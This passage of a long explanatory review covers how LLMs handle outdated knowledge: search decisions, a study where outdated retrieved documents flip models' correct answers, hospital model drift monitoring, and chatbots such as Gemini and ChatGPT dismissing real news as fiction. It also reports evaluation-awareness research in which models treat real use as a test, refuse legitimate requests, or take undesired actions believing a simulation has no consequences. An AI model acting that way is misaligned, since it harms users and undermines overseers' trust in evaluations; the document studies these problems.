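| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 584 | 3.13 | 2.50 | 3.85 |
| Grok-4.3 | 766 | 3.81 | 3.30 | 4.42 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 825 | 3.29 | 3.41 | 4.36 |

Amani and colleagues conclude from the high scores in the last column that the models judge well when they don't need to search. However, the researchers did not rerun the messages in that column with a forced search, which might have improved the replies. Comparing the last two columns is more informative. Without search, every model scored at least about one point lower on messages for which it had chosen to search than on the others, so its choices were related to difficulty.

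The models may still not have chosen well overall. Claude searched almost six times as often as GPT-5.3-chat, and searching slightly lowered its accuracy score. The size of that drop is uncertain because the rating model's accuracy scores came within one point of the typical human score on only 67% of a small sample. The messages also came from ordinary conversations, with no record of which ones concerned facts that had changed.

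All four models date from between February and May 2026. Developers have since released several generations of models, which may search more selectively.

### Searching when no answer exists

Developers could prevent missed searches by making models search every time, but this can lower accuracy and costs money. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) examined both effects in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*. They built a set of 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable because the answer is unknown ("Who won the 2030 World Cup in football?"), the premise is false ("How many eggs do tigers lay?") or the question is ambiguous ("What is the capital of Georgia?"). Models should respond to these by abstaining or asking for clarification.

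Across nine models, access to a search tool raised accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8% but lowered correct abstention on the unanswerable ones from 54.7% to 47.7%. More than half of that fall came from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which dropped from 60.8% to 27.5%. The other eight fell by only about 2.5 points on average.

Xie and colleagues also measured token use per correct response. They added the tokens a model generated, a quarter of the tokens it read and 500 for each search, then divided the total by the number of correct answers and correct abstentions. On average, search doubled this figure, from 382 to 765. When they allowed OpenAI's o4-mini more searches, its accuracy on answerable questions levelled off at about seven searches, while its abstentions got worse and its token use per correct response kept rising. Higher reasoning effort nearly tripled token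 use per correct response and raised accuracy by half a point, while correct abstention fell by 1.2 points.

A fixed list of unanswerable questions wouldn't solve this, because some of them later become answerable. The World Cup question has no answer in 2026 but will have one after the tournament. If a model trained in 2026 and still in use in 2031 replied that the tournament hadn't taken place, its answer would be out of date, and a single search would then be worthwhile.

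### When the retrieved page is out of date

Search results can also be out of date. In *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026), Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger collected 317 cases from medicine, law, software and platform policy in which official advice or rules had been reversed. One is the US Supreme Court's 2024 decision to overrule the Chevron doctrine, under which judges had deferred to federal agencies for four decades.

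Ahmed and colleagues first asked each question without any document. If the model gave the current answer, they asked again and included a short statement of the old position, taken from a real source and labelled with its year. They counted an answer as poisoned if it changed from right to wrong.

Outdated documents led a Llama model to change 30% of its right answers to wrong ones, and a Qwen model to change 37%. The rates rose to 66% and 75% when the prompt told the models to follow the document if it conflicted with their prior knowledge. Newer and more accurate models were vulnerable too. GPT-5.5 answered at least 92% of the questions correctly on its own, but outdated documents led it to change 74 of its 83 right answers about medicine to wrong ones.

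Models followed up-to-date documents in 97% to 100% of trials, which is what a search tool requires. A model should accept a newer page when its memory is out of date, but keep to its memory when the page is out of date. Always trusting the page or always trusting memory fails in one of these cases, so the model has to work out whether the document still applies.

Ahmed and colleagues tested this in a further experiment with 50 of the reversals. They kept the question and the old document the same and changed only the date on which the model was supposed to be answering, so that the document was valid in one version and superseded in the other. Changing the date alone made little difference. But when the prompt also stated when the old advice stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched from the old answer to the current one in all 50 cases. Llama-3.1-70B did so in 47 cases when the prompt gave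 the expiry date in a sentence and in all 50 when the prompt gave it in a table.

This result is less damning because the dates alone can't show whether advice from a 2015 document was still valid in 2025. A model needs either its own memory of the reversal or some other sign of it. In the poisoning test, however, the models had already given the current answer without help, and many still abandoned it. That test is harsher than most real searches, which return several pages, some of them probably current.

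Ranking search results by date as well as relevance can help somewhat. Ahmed and colleagues tested this by giving models sets of one current and two outdated documents. The ranking reduced poisoning by 4.6 to 10 percentage points when the dates were accurate. The gains were small when dates were missing, and wrong dates could push the outdated documents to the top.

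## Monitoring of predictive models in hospitals and other services

The classifiers that hospitals and lenders use turn a record or an image into a number. Unlike a language model with a search tool, they cannot look for newer evidence first. A loss of accuracy therefore has to be detected from outside the model, by the staff who work with it, by statistical tests on incoming data, or by later comparing predictions with outcomes.

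### The sepsis alert that a hospital switched off

The Epic Sepsis Model, sold by the health-records company Epic Systems, scores hospital patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and alerts staff when a score passes a threshold. In April 2020 the University of Michigan paused these alerts, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient.

The pause followed nurses' reports of too many alerts, according to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021). *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) reports that the hospital's committee for clinical AI decided on the pause. Neither paper mentions a warning from an automated monitor.

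Wong and colleagues counted alerts at 24 hospitals in four US health systems, including Michigan's, and aligned the hospitals by the date of their first COVID-19 case.

| Week | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks before the first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 1 week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
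| 2 weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 5 weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Part of the rise occurred because hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the patients who remained were sicker on average. If none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert, the share would have gone from 9% to 14% with no new alerts. The 410 additional alerts a day may have been correct alerts about very ill patients, or false ones.

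Finlayson and colleagues call the alerts spurious and say that the pandemic changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. This would be concept drift, since the same temperature now indicated a different illness. The explanation is plausible, but Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy and say only that a shift could have caused the increase. (Karandeep Singh of the University of Michigan is an author of both papers.) Wong and colleagues add that even accurate alerts might not have suited COVID-19 patients, because many hospitals designed their response to an alert around bacterial sepsis.

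A simple monitor might have been slightly faster than the nurses. The share of patients with an alert stayed at 9% or 10% for nine weeks, through the week of the first case. An alarm set to go off above 12% would have been triggered by the figure for the week that began 14 days after the first case, so by day 20 at the latest. Michigan paused the alerts between days 21 and 28, and the nurses must have complained before that. A single hospital's count would also be noisier than this average over 24 hospitals. The alarm would have shown only that alerts had become more frequent, which the nurses already knew.

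Staff notice extra alerts because each one interrupts them. A model that began to miss patients would interrupt staff less, and probably nobody would complain. *dashi* (Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues, 2026), a paper on software for charting shifts in health data, uses the term "silent failures" for models that keep making predictions without any warning after their statistical assumptions no longer hold.

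Hospitals can learn of many changes before they appear in the data. Finlayson and colleagues list changes such as a more sensitive blood test for heart damage, a new version of the standard diagnosis codes, and an update to the records software. Someone in the hospital knows when each takes effect and can recheck the affected models then. The list also includes gradual changes, such as the spread of statins, which left heart-risk models miscalibrated. For every change, they assign tasks to the oversight committee and to frontline clinicians, who should report predictions that conflict with their own judgement.

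### Chest X-rays during the first COVID-19 wave

Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, tested whether automated methods would have detected the arrival of COVID-19. They used a classifier for 14 findings and 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at a three-site hospital system in Mississauga, Canada.

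They compared two ways of monitoring it. One tracked the classifier's AUROC, using reference answers that software extracted from the radiologists' reports. The other was a two-sample test, which needed no reference answers. It compared 500 recent images with 500 older ones, using a numerical summary of each image and the classifier's outputs. Each set came from a 30-day period, with 30 days between the two periods.

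The AUROC hardly changed during the first wave. The two-sample test detected both the arrival of COVID-19 and the end of the wave, "though with a delay" whose length the paper doesn't give. The design causes some delay because images from the first days of an outbreak make up only a small part of a 30-day period. Fewer patients came for X-rays at the start of the pandemic, so the researchers had to lengthen the periods until each held 500 images, which slows the monitor in the kind of emergency it is meant to detect.

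Kore and colleagues conclude that performance is a poor proxy for drift, which is right but doesn't settle whether the drift mattered. A flat AUROC may mean that the classifier found the 14 findings as well as before, and so no action was needed. But the flat score may also be misleading. COVID-19 was not one of the 14 findings, so the score didn't measure whether the classifier could recognise the new disease. The software that produced the reference answers could itself have drifted. An average over 14 findings can also hide a decline in one of them. When the researchers simulated a change in the mix of hospital sites, the average scores changed by less than 3%, while scores for individual findings were more sensitive.

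In other simulations, the test's sensitivity varied with the number of images and the type of patient. With 4,000 images in each set, the test detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but it detected an increase in patients aged 65 and over only at 30%. It detected an increase in male patients only at 40% with 4,000 images, and the result never reached significance with 500. The Mississauga archive contains about 4,000 usable images a month, so even this large system could run the more sensitive version on fresh images only about once a month.

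### Patient records in Toronto

Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, ran a similar test on the records of 143,049 patients from the general medical wards of seven Toronto hospitals. Their model predicted each day whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks. The detector compared the distribution of the model's outputs across different groups or periods, so it could be used before the patients' outcomes were known.

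When Subasri and colleagues compared the pandemic as a whole with earlier years, the detector found no shift. When they ran it every day on the latest 14 days of data, it found one in April 2020, during the first wave and Ontario's first lockdown. A long window can average out a brief change, but a short one contains fewer patients, and they chose 14 days partly as a compromise.

The detector found no shift when two hospitals switched to a more sensitive test for troponin, a sign of heart damage, in February 2015. It did find shifts at another hospital in 2015 and 2018, when doctors changed how often they ordered two other blood tests, BNP and D-dimer. Alongside these shifts, the model's AUROC fell by 0.12 for patients with respiratory disease, and the BNP change lowered it by 0.26 for patients with diseases of the nervous system.

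They also retrained the model whenever the detector raised an alarm, and report that this increased AUROC during the pandemic by 0.44 compared with leaving the model unchanged. That figure is hard to believe because AUROC can't exceed 1, so the unchanged model would have had to score 0.56 or below, close to guessing. It scored between 0.75 and 0.87 in the diagnostic groups for which they give figures. Retraining may well have helped, but we can't use this figure to estimate how much.

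### Alarms without harm

Some alarms in Toronto coincided with a worse model, but there was no sign of this in Mississauga. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, October 2026) reports an experiment designed to separate detectable changes from damaging ones. It used two public chest X-ray classifiers. Each summarises an image as 1,024 numbers and computes its 18 outputs as weighted sums of those numbers. The researchers changed the numbers in ways that cancel out in every sum, so the summary changed but all 18 outputs stayed the same.

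A monitor that tracked the summary raised an alarm in all six of these trials, even though no prediction had changed, while one that tracked the outputs never did. The researchers then altered the images themselves in 30 ways, for example with blur or lower contrast. The summary monitor reacted to 97% of these alterations and the output monitor to 52%. Signals from the outputs were more useful for estimating how much the classifiers' probabilities had worsened, as measured by the Brier score, and neither signal from the summary beat a simple average.

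The changes were artificial, and both classifiers fell short of the minimum accuracy that Badea and colleagues had set before the experiment. The result still gives hospitals a reason to watch outputs as well as inputs. It doesn't justify watching outputs alone, because one of the summary signals ranked best for a different kind of harm, a loss of AUROC.

Some shifts escape all of these monitors because the hospital never recorded the attribute that changed. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* gives the example of an eye-disease screening tool that developers test on a varied population but hospitals use mainly on one subgroup. The paper notes that the features defining such a subgroup often go unmeasured.

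### How fast deployed models age

A hospital that knew how quickly its models decline could recheck them on a schedule and rely less on alarms. In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) tried to measure this decline in 128 combinations of 32 datasets and four standard types of model. For each combination, they trained the model on one year of data ending on a random date, tested it on data from a random later date, and repeated this 20,000 times. They divided the later squared error by the error at the time of training, so a ratio of 2 means the error had doubled.

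They report that quality declined in 91% of the combinations. That figure is much less general than it looks.

- The paper doesn't state how large an increase in error counted as a decline.
- Fifteen of the datasets are flight delays at American airports and 11 are share prices. The other six cover waiting times at four outpatient clinics and the weather in one Swiss city. Airports in one country share their storms and holidays, so the 128 results are far from independent.
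- All the models predicted a quantity, such as a delay or a price, and none assigned a class. Some of these tasks are bound to go wrong. A random forest, one of the four types, can't predict a share price above the highest it met in training, so a steadily rising price defeats it.
- The deployments were simulations on old data, with nobody using the predictions.

Vela and colleagues also argue that ageing is separate from drift in the data. Their best evidence is a weather dataset on which a linear model stayed accurate while a neural network began to fail after a good first year. But a frozen model is a fixed function, so its average error can change only if the inputs, the right answers or the relation between them change. The comparison therefore shows that the same drift can make one model fail and leave another accurate, so a hospital can't infer whether one model is still accurate from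 the performance of another that uses the same data.

As with the school portraits, error didn't always rise steadily as a model aged. Errors in predicting flight delays and patients' waiting times rose and fell over a yearly cycle, although the original data showed no obvious seasonal pattern.

In lending, where the record is longer, the loan study by Rahman and Tabassum described earlier also compared the costs of updating policies, counting five units for retraining and one for adjusting the probabilities. Retraining every year for nine years cost 45 units. Their drift-triggered rule cost 12, apparently including an initial training run, and kept about 60% of the gain in AUROC. The weights are assumptions, but the direction of the difference is believable because a lender may need approval from risk committees and regulators after each change to its scores.

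The experiment uses the outcomes of loans issued in 2014 to adjust the probabilities for 2015. A real lender would have a harder task, because someone who borrowed in December 2014 may not default until 2016. The lender would have to work with older or incomplete outcomes.

### A worked example of late outcomes

Suppose the hospital from the earlier examples also scores patients at discharge. Each month it discharges 1,000 people and flags 200 of them as having a 30% risk of returning within 90 days, so about 60 of the 200 should return. On 1 July a new drug halves that risk, so only about 30 of the patients flagged in July will return.

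As in the earlier drug example, one month of patients is enough to detect the change reliably. But the last of these patients leave on 31 July, and their 90 days end on 29 October. If the records take another month to complete, the count is ready at the end of November. By then the hospital has flagged 1,000 patients since the drug arrived and estimated each patient's risk at twice what it should be.

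Counting returns within 30 days would bring the answer forward by two months. It would also miss any change that affects only later returns.

For some models, including those that read images, an expert has to determine the right answer, so hospitals check only a small sample. Kore and colleagues describe how this sample can go out of date. Suppose 90% of patients are men, and each month staff check the alerts of 90 men and 10 women. They find seven false alerts among the men and two among the women, or 9% overall. If the population then changes to 90% women and staff keep sampling as before, they will still find a false alert rate of 9%, although the true rate is now about 19%.

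### The cost of avoiding false alarms

Hospitals can test incoming data without waiting for outcomes, but frequent tests produce the false alarms described earlier. If the hospital tests 40 inputs a week, each with a 1% risk of a false alarm, it will have about 21 false alarms a year. To reduce that to one every ten years, it would have to set the risk for each test at about 1 in 20,800.

The stricter rule misses more real changes. One of the 40 inputs is the blood test from the winter-virus example, where the share of abnormal results rose from 15% to 20%. With 250 patients a week, the 1% rule would detect this rise in about a third of weeks, and the stricter rule in about one week in twenty. Over a twelve-week winter, the stricter rule would more likely than not miss the rise entirely.

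Overlapping test periods also make alarms harder to interpret. The Toronto detector ran daily on 14 days of data, so consecutive tests shared 13 days. A single unusual fortnight can therefore set off several alarms in a row, which can look like confirmation of a real change. If nothing changed over the 18 months of the Toronto simulation, a 1% threshold would produce five or six false alarms on average, and they would tend to cluster.

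### When treatment changes the outcome

Now suppose there is no new drug, and the hospital sends a nurse to visit every flagged patient at home. The visits halve the risk of return. The hospital again counts about 30 returns where the score predicted 60, and its monitor again signals drift, even though the score correctly predicted what would have happened without the visits. From the counts alone, the hospital can't tell whether the score has gone out of date or has helped prevent returns.

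Retraining would make things worse. The new model would learn from the records that these patients have a 15% risk. If the hospital then stopped flagging them, the visits would end and the risk would return to 30%. Subasri and colleagues list such feedback loops among the dangers of continually updating a model.

A hospital can solve this problem by comparing patients who had a visit with similar patients who didn't. If the nurses can see only 150 of the 200 and the hospital chooses them by lot, the other 50 show whether the score is still accurate. About 15 of them should return if it is, and seven or eight if a drug has halved the risk. An alarm set at nine or fewer returns would catch the change about 79% of the time, with a false alarm in about 4% of months. This works only if the patients who miss out are chosen at random, which is hard to defend once the hospital knows that the visits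 help. If nurses pick the patients who seem to need visits most, the other 50 will be healthier than the score suggests even without drift.

### What regulators ask for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises medical devices, including those that use AI. FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) states that many of these AI devices are tested mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, which don't predict how they will behave in a changing environment. The agency published the request on 30 September 2025, according to Covington's *FDA Requests Public Comment on Real-World Evaluation of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), and took comments until 1 December. It asked manufacturers and hospitals which measures they track, what triggers a closer look, and how they respond when performance falls. FDA says the request is not guidance and sets no expectations.

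The FDA (2026) has since continued to consult, issuing a discussion paper on 18 August to seek views on generative AI in medical devices, including how to monitor these devices once they are on the market. In October, Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that AI guidance was among the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year. The physician Yesil (2026) writes in *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* that more than 1,600 authorised AI devices are now available, and that a new FDA contract is meant to give regulators their first central way to track how the devices perform.

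Article 72 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to collect and analyse data on how those systems perform throughout their lifetime, and to document this monitoring.

In March 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American agency that develops technical standards, published a survey of the problem, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026). The survey draws on three NIST workshops with staff from more than ten federal agencies and about 200 outside experts, and on a review of 87 papers. It imposes no duties and mainly concerns generative AI, but hospitals face the same obstacles. Participants lacked reference answers, agreed baselines and a plan for what to do after an alarm. One asked, "How to detect when a model becomes stale?" Another asked how monitoring for drift should change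 when its results lead quickly to interventions.

None of these documents requires a model to signal that its own knowledge is out of date. The FDA comes closest when it asks how to balance automated monitoring with expert review, but that monitoring could run entirely outside the device. A frozen risk score could not meet a duty to detect every kind of staleness, because it never receives new outcomes. A regulator could still ask for less, for example that the device display the dates of its training data and warn users when a patient's record looks unlike anything in that data.

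## Reports of chatbots rejecting recent events

Chatbot users have exposed failures by publishing their conversations, much as nurses' complaints exposed the excess of sepsis alerts at the University of Michigan. In the best-known cases, a user's message or a search result contained evidence that the world had changed, and the model rejected it, so a lack of information can't fully explain these failures.

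One genuine conversation can show that a chatbot sometimes rejects a recent event, but not how often, because people publish the strange replies and ignore the ordinary ones. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users in October 2025. If one in 100,000 of them met such a failure in a given week, 8,000 people would have a conversation worth posting.

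### Gemini 3 and the year 2025

In November 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Google's Gemini 3 through early access. *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine*, a review of the model, quotes his account. Gemini denied that it was 2025 and kept inventing reasons why Karpathy must be tricking it. When he gave it articles and images from that year, it replied that he had made them with generative AI. It cited "dead giveaways" in real Wikipedia entries and tiny details in Google Image Search thumbnails as signs of forgery.

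Karpathy then noticed that he had left the Google Search tool off. Once he turned it on, the model searched the web and accepted the date. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* adds that the model apologised.

Karpathy thought he might have had an earlier version with an outdated system prompt. If so, the developer's instructions may have supported the wrong year, and the model had only the user's word that they were wrong. But other users had the same problem when the system prompt gave the correct date. The review also quotes Alice Blair, who writes a newsletter about AI. In her case, the system prompt gave the date as 18 November 2025, but the model's reasoning treated this date as being in the future. The model doubted that GPT-5, by then three months old, was real and edited her newsletter as a work of fiction, but the edits she received showed no sign of this.

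The problem also occurred before Gemini 3. *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a user's post on Google's developer forum, describes an April 2025 conversation in which the earlier model attributed dates in 2025 to a faulty system clock. When the user questioned this, the model apologised, then described 3 April 2025 as about a year away. A single stale prompt can't explain a fault that appears in two generations of a model. Training is a more likely cause because it strongly influences which year a model states, but these conversations can't confirm it.

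### Search results treated as fiction

Chatbots sometimes doubt recent events even with search turned on, although turning it on resolved Karpathy's case. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* (jefftk, 2026), a blog post from February, quotes reasoning that Gemini 3.0 Pro displayed before answering. Asked who leads the US Department of War, the model searched and found news stories from 2026 that mentioned Donald Trump's second term. Its reasoning included the comment "That screams alternate reality or satire to me." It then answered correctly that Pete Hegseth led the department.

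Gemini reasoned similarly about other questions. When asked which language models were the most advanced, it classed real ones such as GPT-5.2 as fictional projections. When asked about the vice president hosting an episode of a talk show, it concluded that the search results were "almost certainly simulated" and that someone was testing how it handled invented scenarios. It cited the date in its prompt, 12 February 2026, as evidence.

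According to jefftk, Gemini nearly always reached a reasonable answer, and the main problem was wasted time and computation. Its output correctly identified who led the department, for example. A test that graded only the answers would therefore show few errors.

The reasoning can still matter, because it sometimes includes decisions about what to tell the user. Asked about the most surprising events of 2026 so far, Gemini considered whether the user wanted a "future forecast" framed as "current news". A reader of such an answer could not tell real events from ones the model had extrapolated. The excerpts are a small, hand-picked sample, though, and according to the review of Gemini 3, the reasoning Google displays is lightly summarised, so the exact wording may not be the model's own.

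Gemini's responses expressed doubt about the news stories it found, whereas models in the experiments by Ahmed and colleagues nearly always followed up-to-date documents. The subject matter may explain the difference, since revised medical advice and overturned legal rules are less startling than those news stories.

### The capture of Nicolás Maduro

On 3 January 2026, US forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. Within hours Brian Barrett, the executive editor of Wired, asked several chatbots about it. ChatGPT replied "That didn't happen" and blamed sensational headlines and misinformation for the confusion. Perplexity, an AI search service, replied that no credible reporting supported the premise of the question. The AI critic Marcus, whom Wired had asked for comment, writes in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* that Claude and Google's chatbot did not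 make this mistake.

Wired called the wrong answers "expected behavior", because a model's knowledge ends at its training cutoff, which was September 2024 for the version of ChatGPT that Wired used. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University disagreed in CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026). It had asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, and ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the Tow Center concluded that the fault was ChatGPT's inconsistency about when to search. It called the failure a product defect, since OpenAI advertises that ChatGPT will search when a question requires it.

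The Tow Center is right that a fixed cutoff can't explain two different answers. But the two explanations are more compatible than the dispute suggests. A model that doesn't search has to answer from memory, and the cutoff limits what it can answer that way. Missed searches are also plausible because the models in Kale's experiments failed to search on roughly one in ten questions about changed facts.

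The comparison between 3 and 5 January is imperfect, however, because news coverage had grown in the meantime and OpenAI may have changed something. Marcus tried ChatGPT a couple of hours after reading Barrett's query and thought the company had already patched the problem.

Any such patch was incomplete. Republic World's *How AI Has Skewed Narrative of Venezuelan President Nicolas Maduro's Capture* (2026), published on 5 January, describes another journalist's test of four chatbots. Gemini, Grok and Perplexity confirmed the capture. ChatGPT cited news articles about it but presented them as speculation, and when the journalist asked whether the capture was legal, it called the event fictitious. A missed search could explain the second reply but not the first, which cited the articles. In April, the blog In That Howling Infinite published another long dispute with ChatGPT about Maduro, *Arguing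 with a gaslighting chatbot* (2026), so the problem lasted beyond the first days of the story.

In the same test, ChatGPT stated that Trump was not the sitting US president. Republic World identifies the model as GPT-5.2 and gives its cutoff as 31 August 2025, seven months after Trump took office, so the cutoff can't explain the error. Either an older model produced the reply, or GPT-5.2 relied on the more plentiful text from before the inauguration, just as models often use outdated software functions.

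Perplexity gave a different explanation for its mistake. A spokesperson told Wired that the system had flagged the question as "likely fraud", and CJR explains that this led it to devote less computation to the answer. If the system flagged the question because the news was so surprising, the safeguard would fail on the questions that most need a fresh search. Perplexity's answer falsely stated, with no date attached, that there "has been no invasion", so CJR is too generous in calling it technically accurate for describing Maduro as president "as of late 2025".

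A larger study supports the view that search is the weak point. In February 2026, Suzgun and colleagues tested six chatbots on 2,100 multiple-choice questions about news the BBC had published the same day. Four answered more than 90% correctly, GPT-5 answered 85% and the older GPT-4o mini 69%. In a follow-up test, switching search off reduced accuracy from 89–97% to 51–61%. Failures to find the right source caused more than 70% of errors. But each question stated the date, and the true answer was always one of the five options, so the study doesn't measure how often a chatbot would deny that an event had happened.

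### When disbelief is reasonable

Developers have good reason to train models to challenge premises, because a model that accepted every claim in its prompt would be easy to mislead. Suzgun and colleagues also altered some of their news questions by adding a subtle false premise. The chatbots answered 88% to 96% of the ordinary questions correctly but only 19% to 70% of the altered ones, and the most vulnerable chatbot accepted the invented fact 64% of the time.

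People also fake images of real events. EBU Spotlight's *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated* found that some of the pictures circulating after the raid came from Google's own AI tools. A picture of Maduro under guard was therefore poor evidence of his capture, even though the capture was real.

Another possible influence is defence against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the model will read. These attacks often work by convincing the model that it is in an unusual situation. A reader commenting on the forum copy of *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* wondered whether training against such attacks had made Gemini so suspicious. This is only a guess, but it would explain why Gemini also doubted search results.

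Simple probability shows how a model's suspicion can survive any amount of evidence from a user. Suppose the model initially assigns a 1% chance to the year being 2025 and a 99% chance to it still being 2024, with the user playing a trick. A trickster with an image generator can produce any article or picture that an honest user can, so each new item is about equally likely in both cases and the chance of 2025 stays at about 1%. Search results are harder for a user to fake. If a trick would produce them only once in 10,000 times, they raise the chance of 2025 from 1% to 99%.

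This matches what happened to Karpathy, although nobody has shown that Gemini's computations resemble it. It may also explain why search didn't remove the doubts in February. If the model's alternative explanation is a test with invented search results, those results are again equally likely whether or not the model is being tested.

The mistake in this example is the starting figure of 1%. People use models after their training cutoffs, so a model should assume by default that the current date is later than its cutoff. The date also affects how a model should interpret missing records. If a user mentions a presidential capture in 2023 and the training data contains no record of it, that is strong evidence that it never happened. A missing record is not evidence against a capture in 2026, because the training data would contain no record of it whether or not it happened. ChatGPT could have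 replied that its training data ended before the reported event and that it needed to search.

Better detection of false premises wouldn't be enough on its own. Suzgun and colleagues found that the chatbot best at spotting them, which detected 80%, came second in accuracy on the altered questions. The most accurate chatbot detected only 59% but was better at finding the right source.

### Taking the present for a test

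Gemini's reasoning in February included the idea that someone was testing it, as well as doubts about the date. Alice Blair reports that Gemini 3 often gave her a probability above 99% that it was in a simulated environment. During a casual coding task, its estimates of the probability that it was in an evaluation ranged from 10% to 65%. Such a wide range suggests that the numbers mean little. Blair's explanation, which is plausible but unconfirmed, is that Google trained the model on so many evaluations that it came to treat anything as a likely test.

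A model that mistakes a real request for a test may act differently. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) summarises conflicting evidence on how. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that explicit reasoning about being in a test had little effect on open-weight models' benchmark behaviour. Schoen and colleagues found that it reduced covert actions. Aranguri and Bloom found that it made one model, Kimi K2.5, refuse more often. A model that wrongly suspected a test might therefore refuse some legitimate requests.

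*Models may behave worse when eval aware*, by a team at Google DeepMind, reports the opposite effect in Gemini, which sometimes took more undesired actions when it reasoned that its environment was contrived. It typically treated the situation as a puzzle to solve by unconventional means, or as a simulation without consequences. This is the more worrying possibility for a model that mistakes the present for fiction, because a file it deletes in a supposed simulation may be real. However, these experiments used artificial settings and did not test suspicion that arises from an out-of-date sense of the year.

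OpenAI has measured how often one of its models mistakes real use for a test. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.2 complete ChatGPT conversations and asked whether each was ordinary use or an evaluation. It classified 5.38% of the real conversations as evaluations. A monitor also checked the reasoning GPT-5.2 had produced during the conversations, and found explicit statements about being in an evaluation only 0.018% of the time, or about one in 5,600.

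The lower figure is the better guide to unprompted suspicion, because asking the question prompts the model to consider it. Many of the misclassified conversations involved users who were informally testing the model or wanted help with school assignments, so recent dates don't seem to have been the main cause. Neither figure can be applied to Gemini, and both might exclude reasoning that treats the news as fiction without mentioning a test. Google and OpenAI have released newer models since these incidents, and those models may behave differently.

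A model may have no reliable way to tell from a session whether it is being tested. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) paired real coding sessions by staff of the UK AI Security Institute with simulated sessions on similar tasks, then asked models which one came from an evaluation. Most did worse than chance, and the best was right 62% of the time. Since a model can't count on recognising a good simulation, the safer default is to treat recent dates and surprising search results as real. Developers can encourage this in training. One commenter on *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* proposed telling models during training that their knowledge will one day be months out of date, and that the news will then surprise them as much as it would a person returning from months of isolation.
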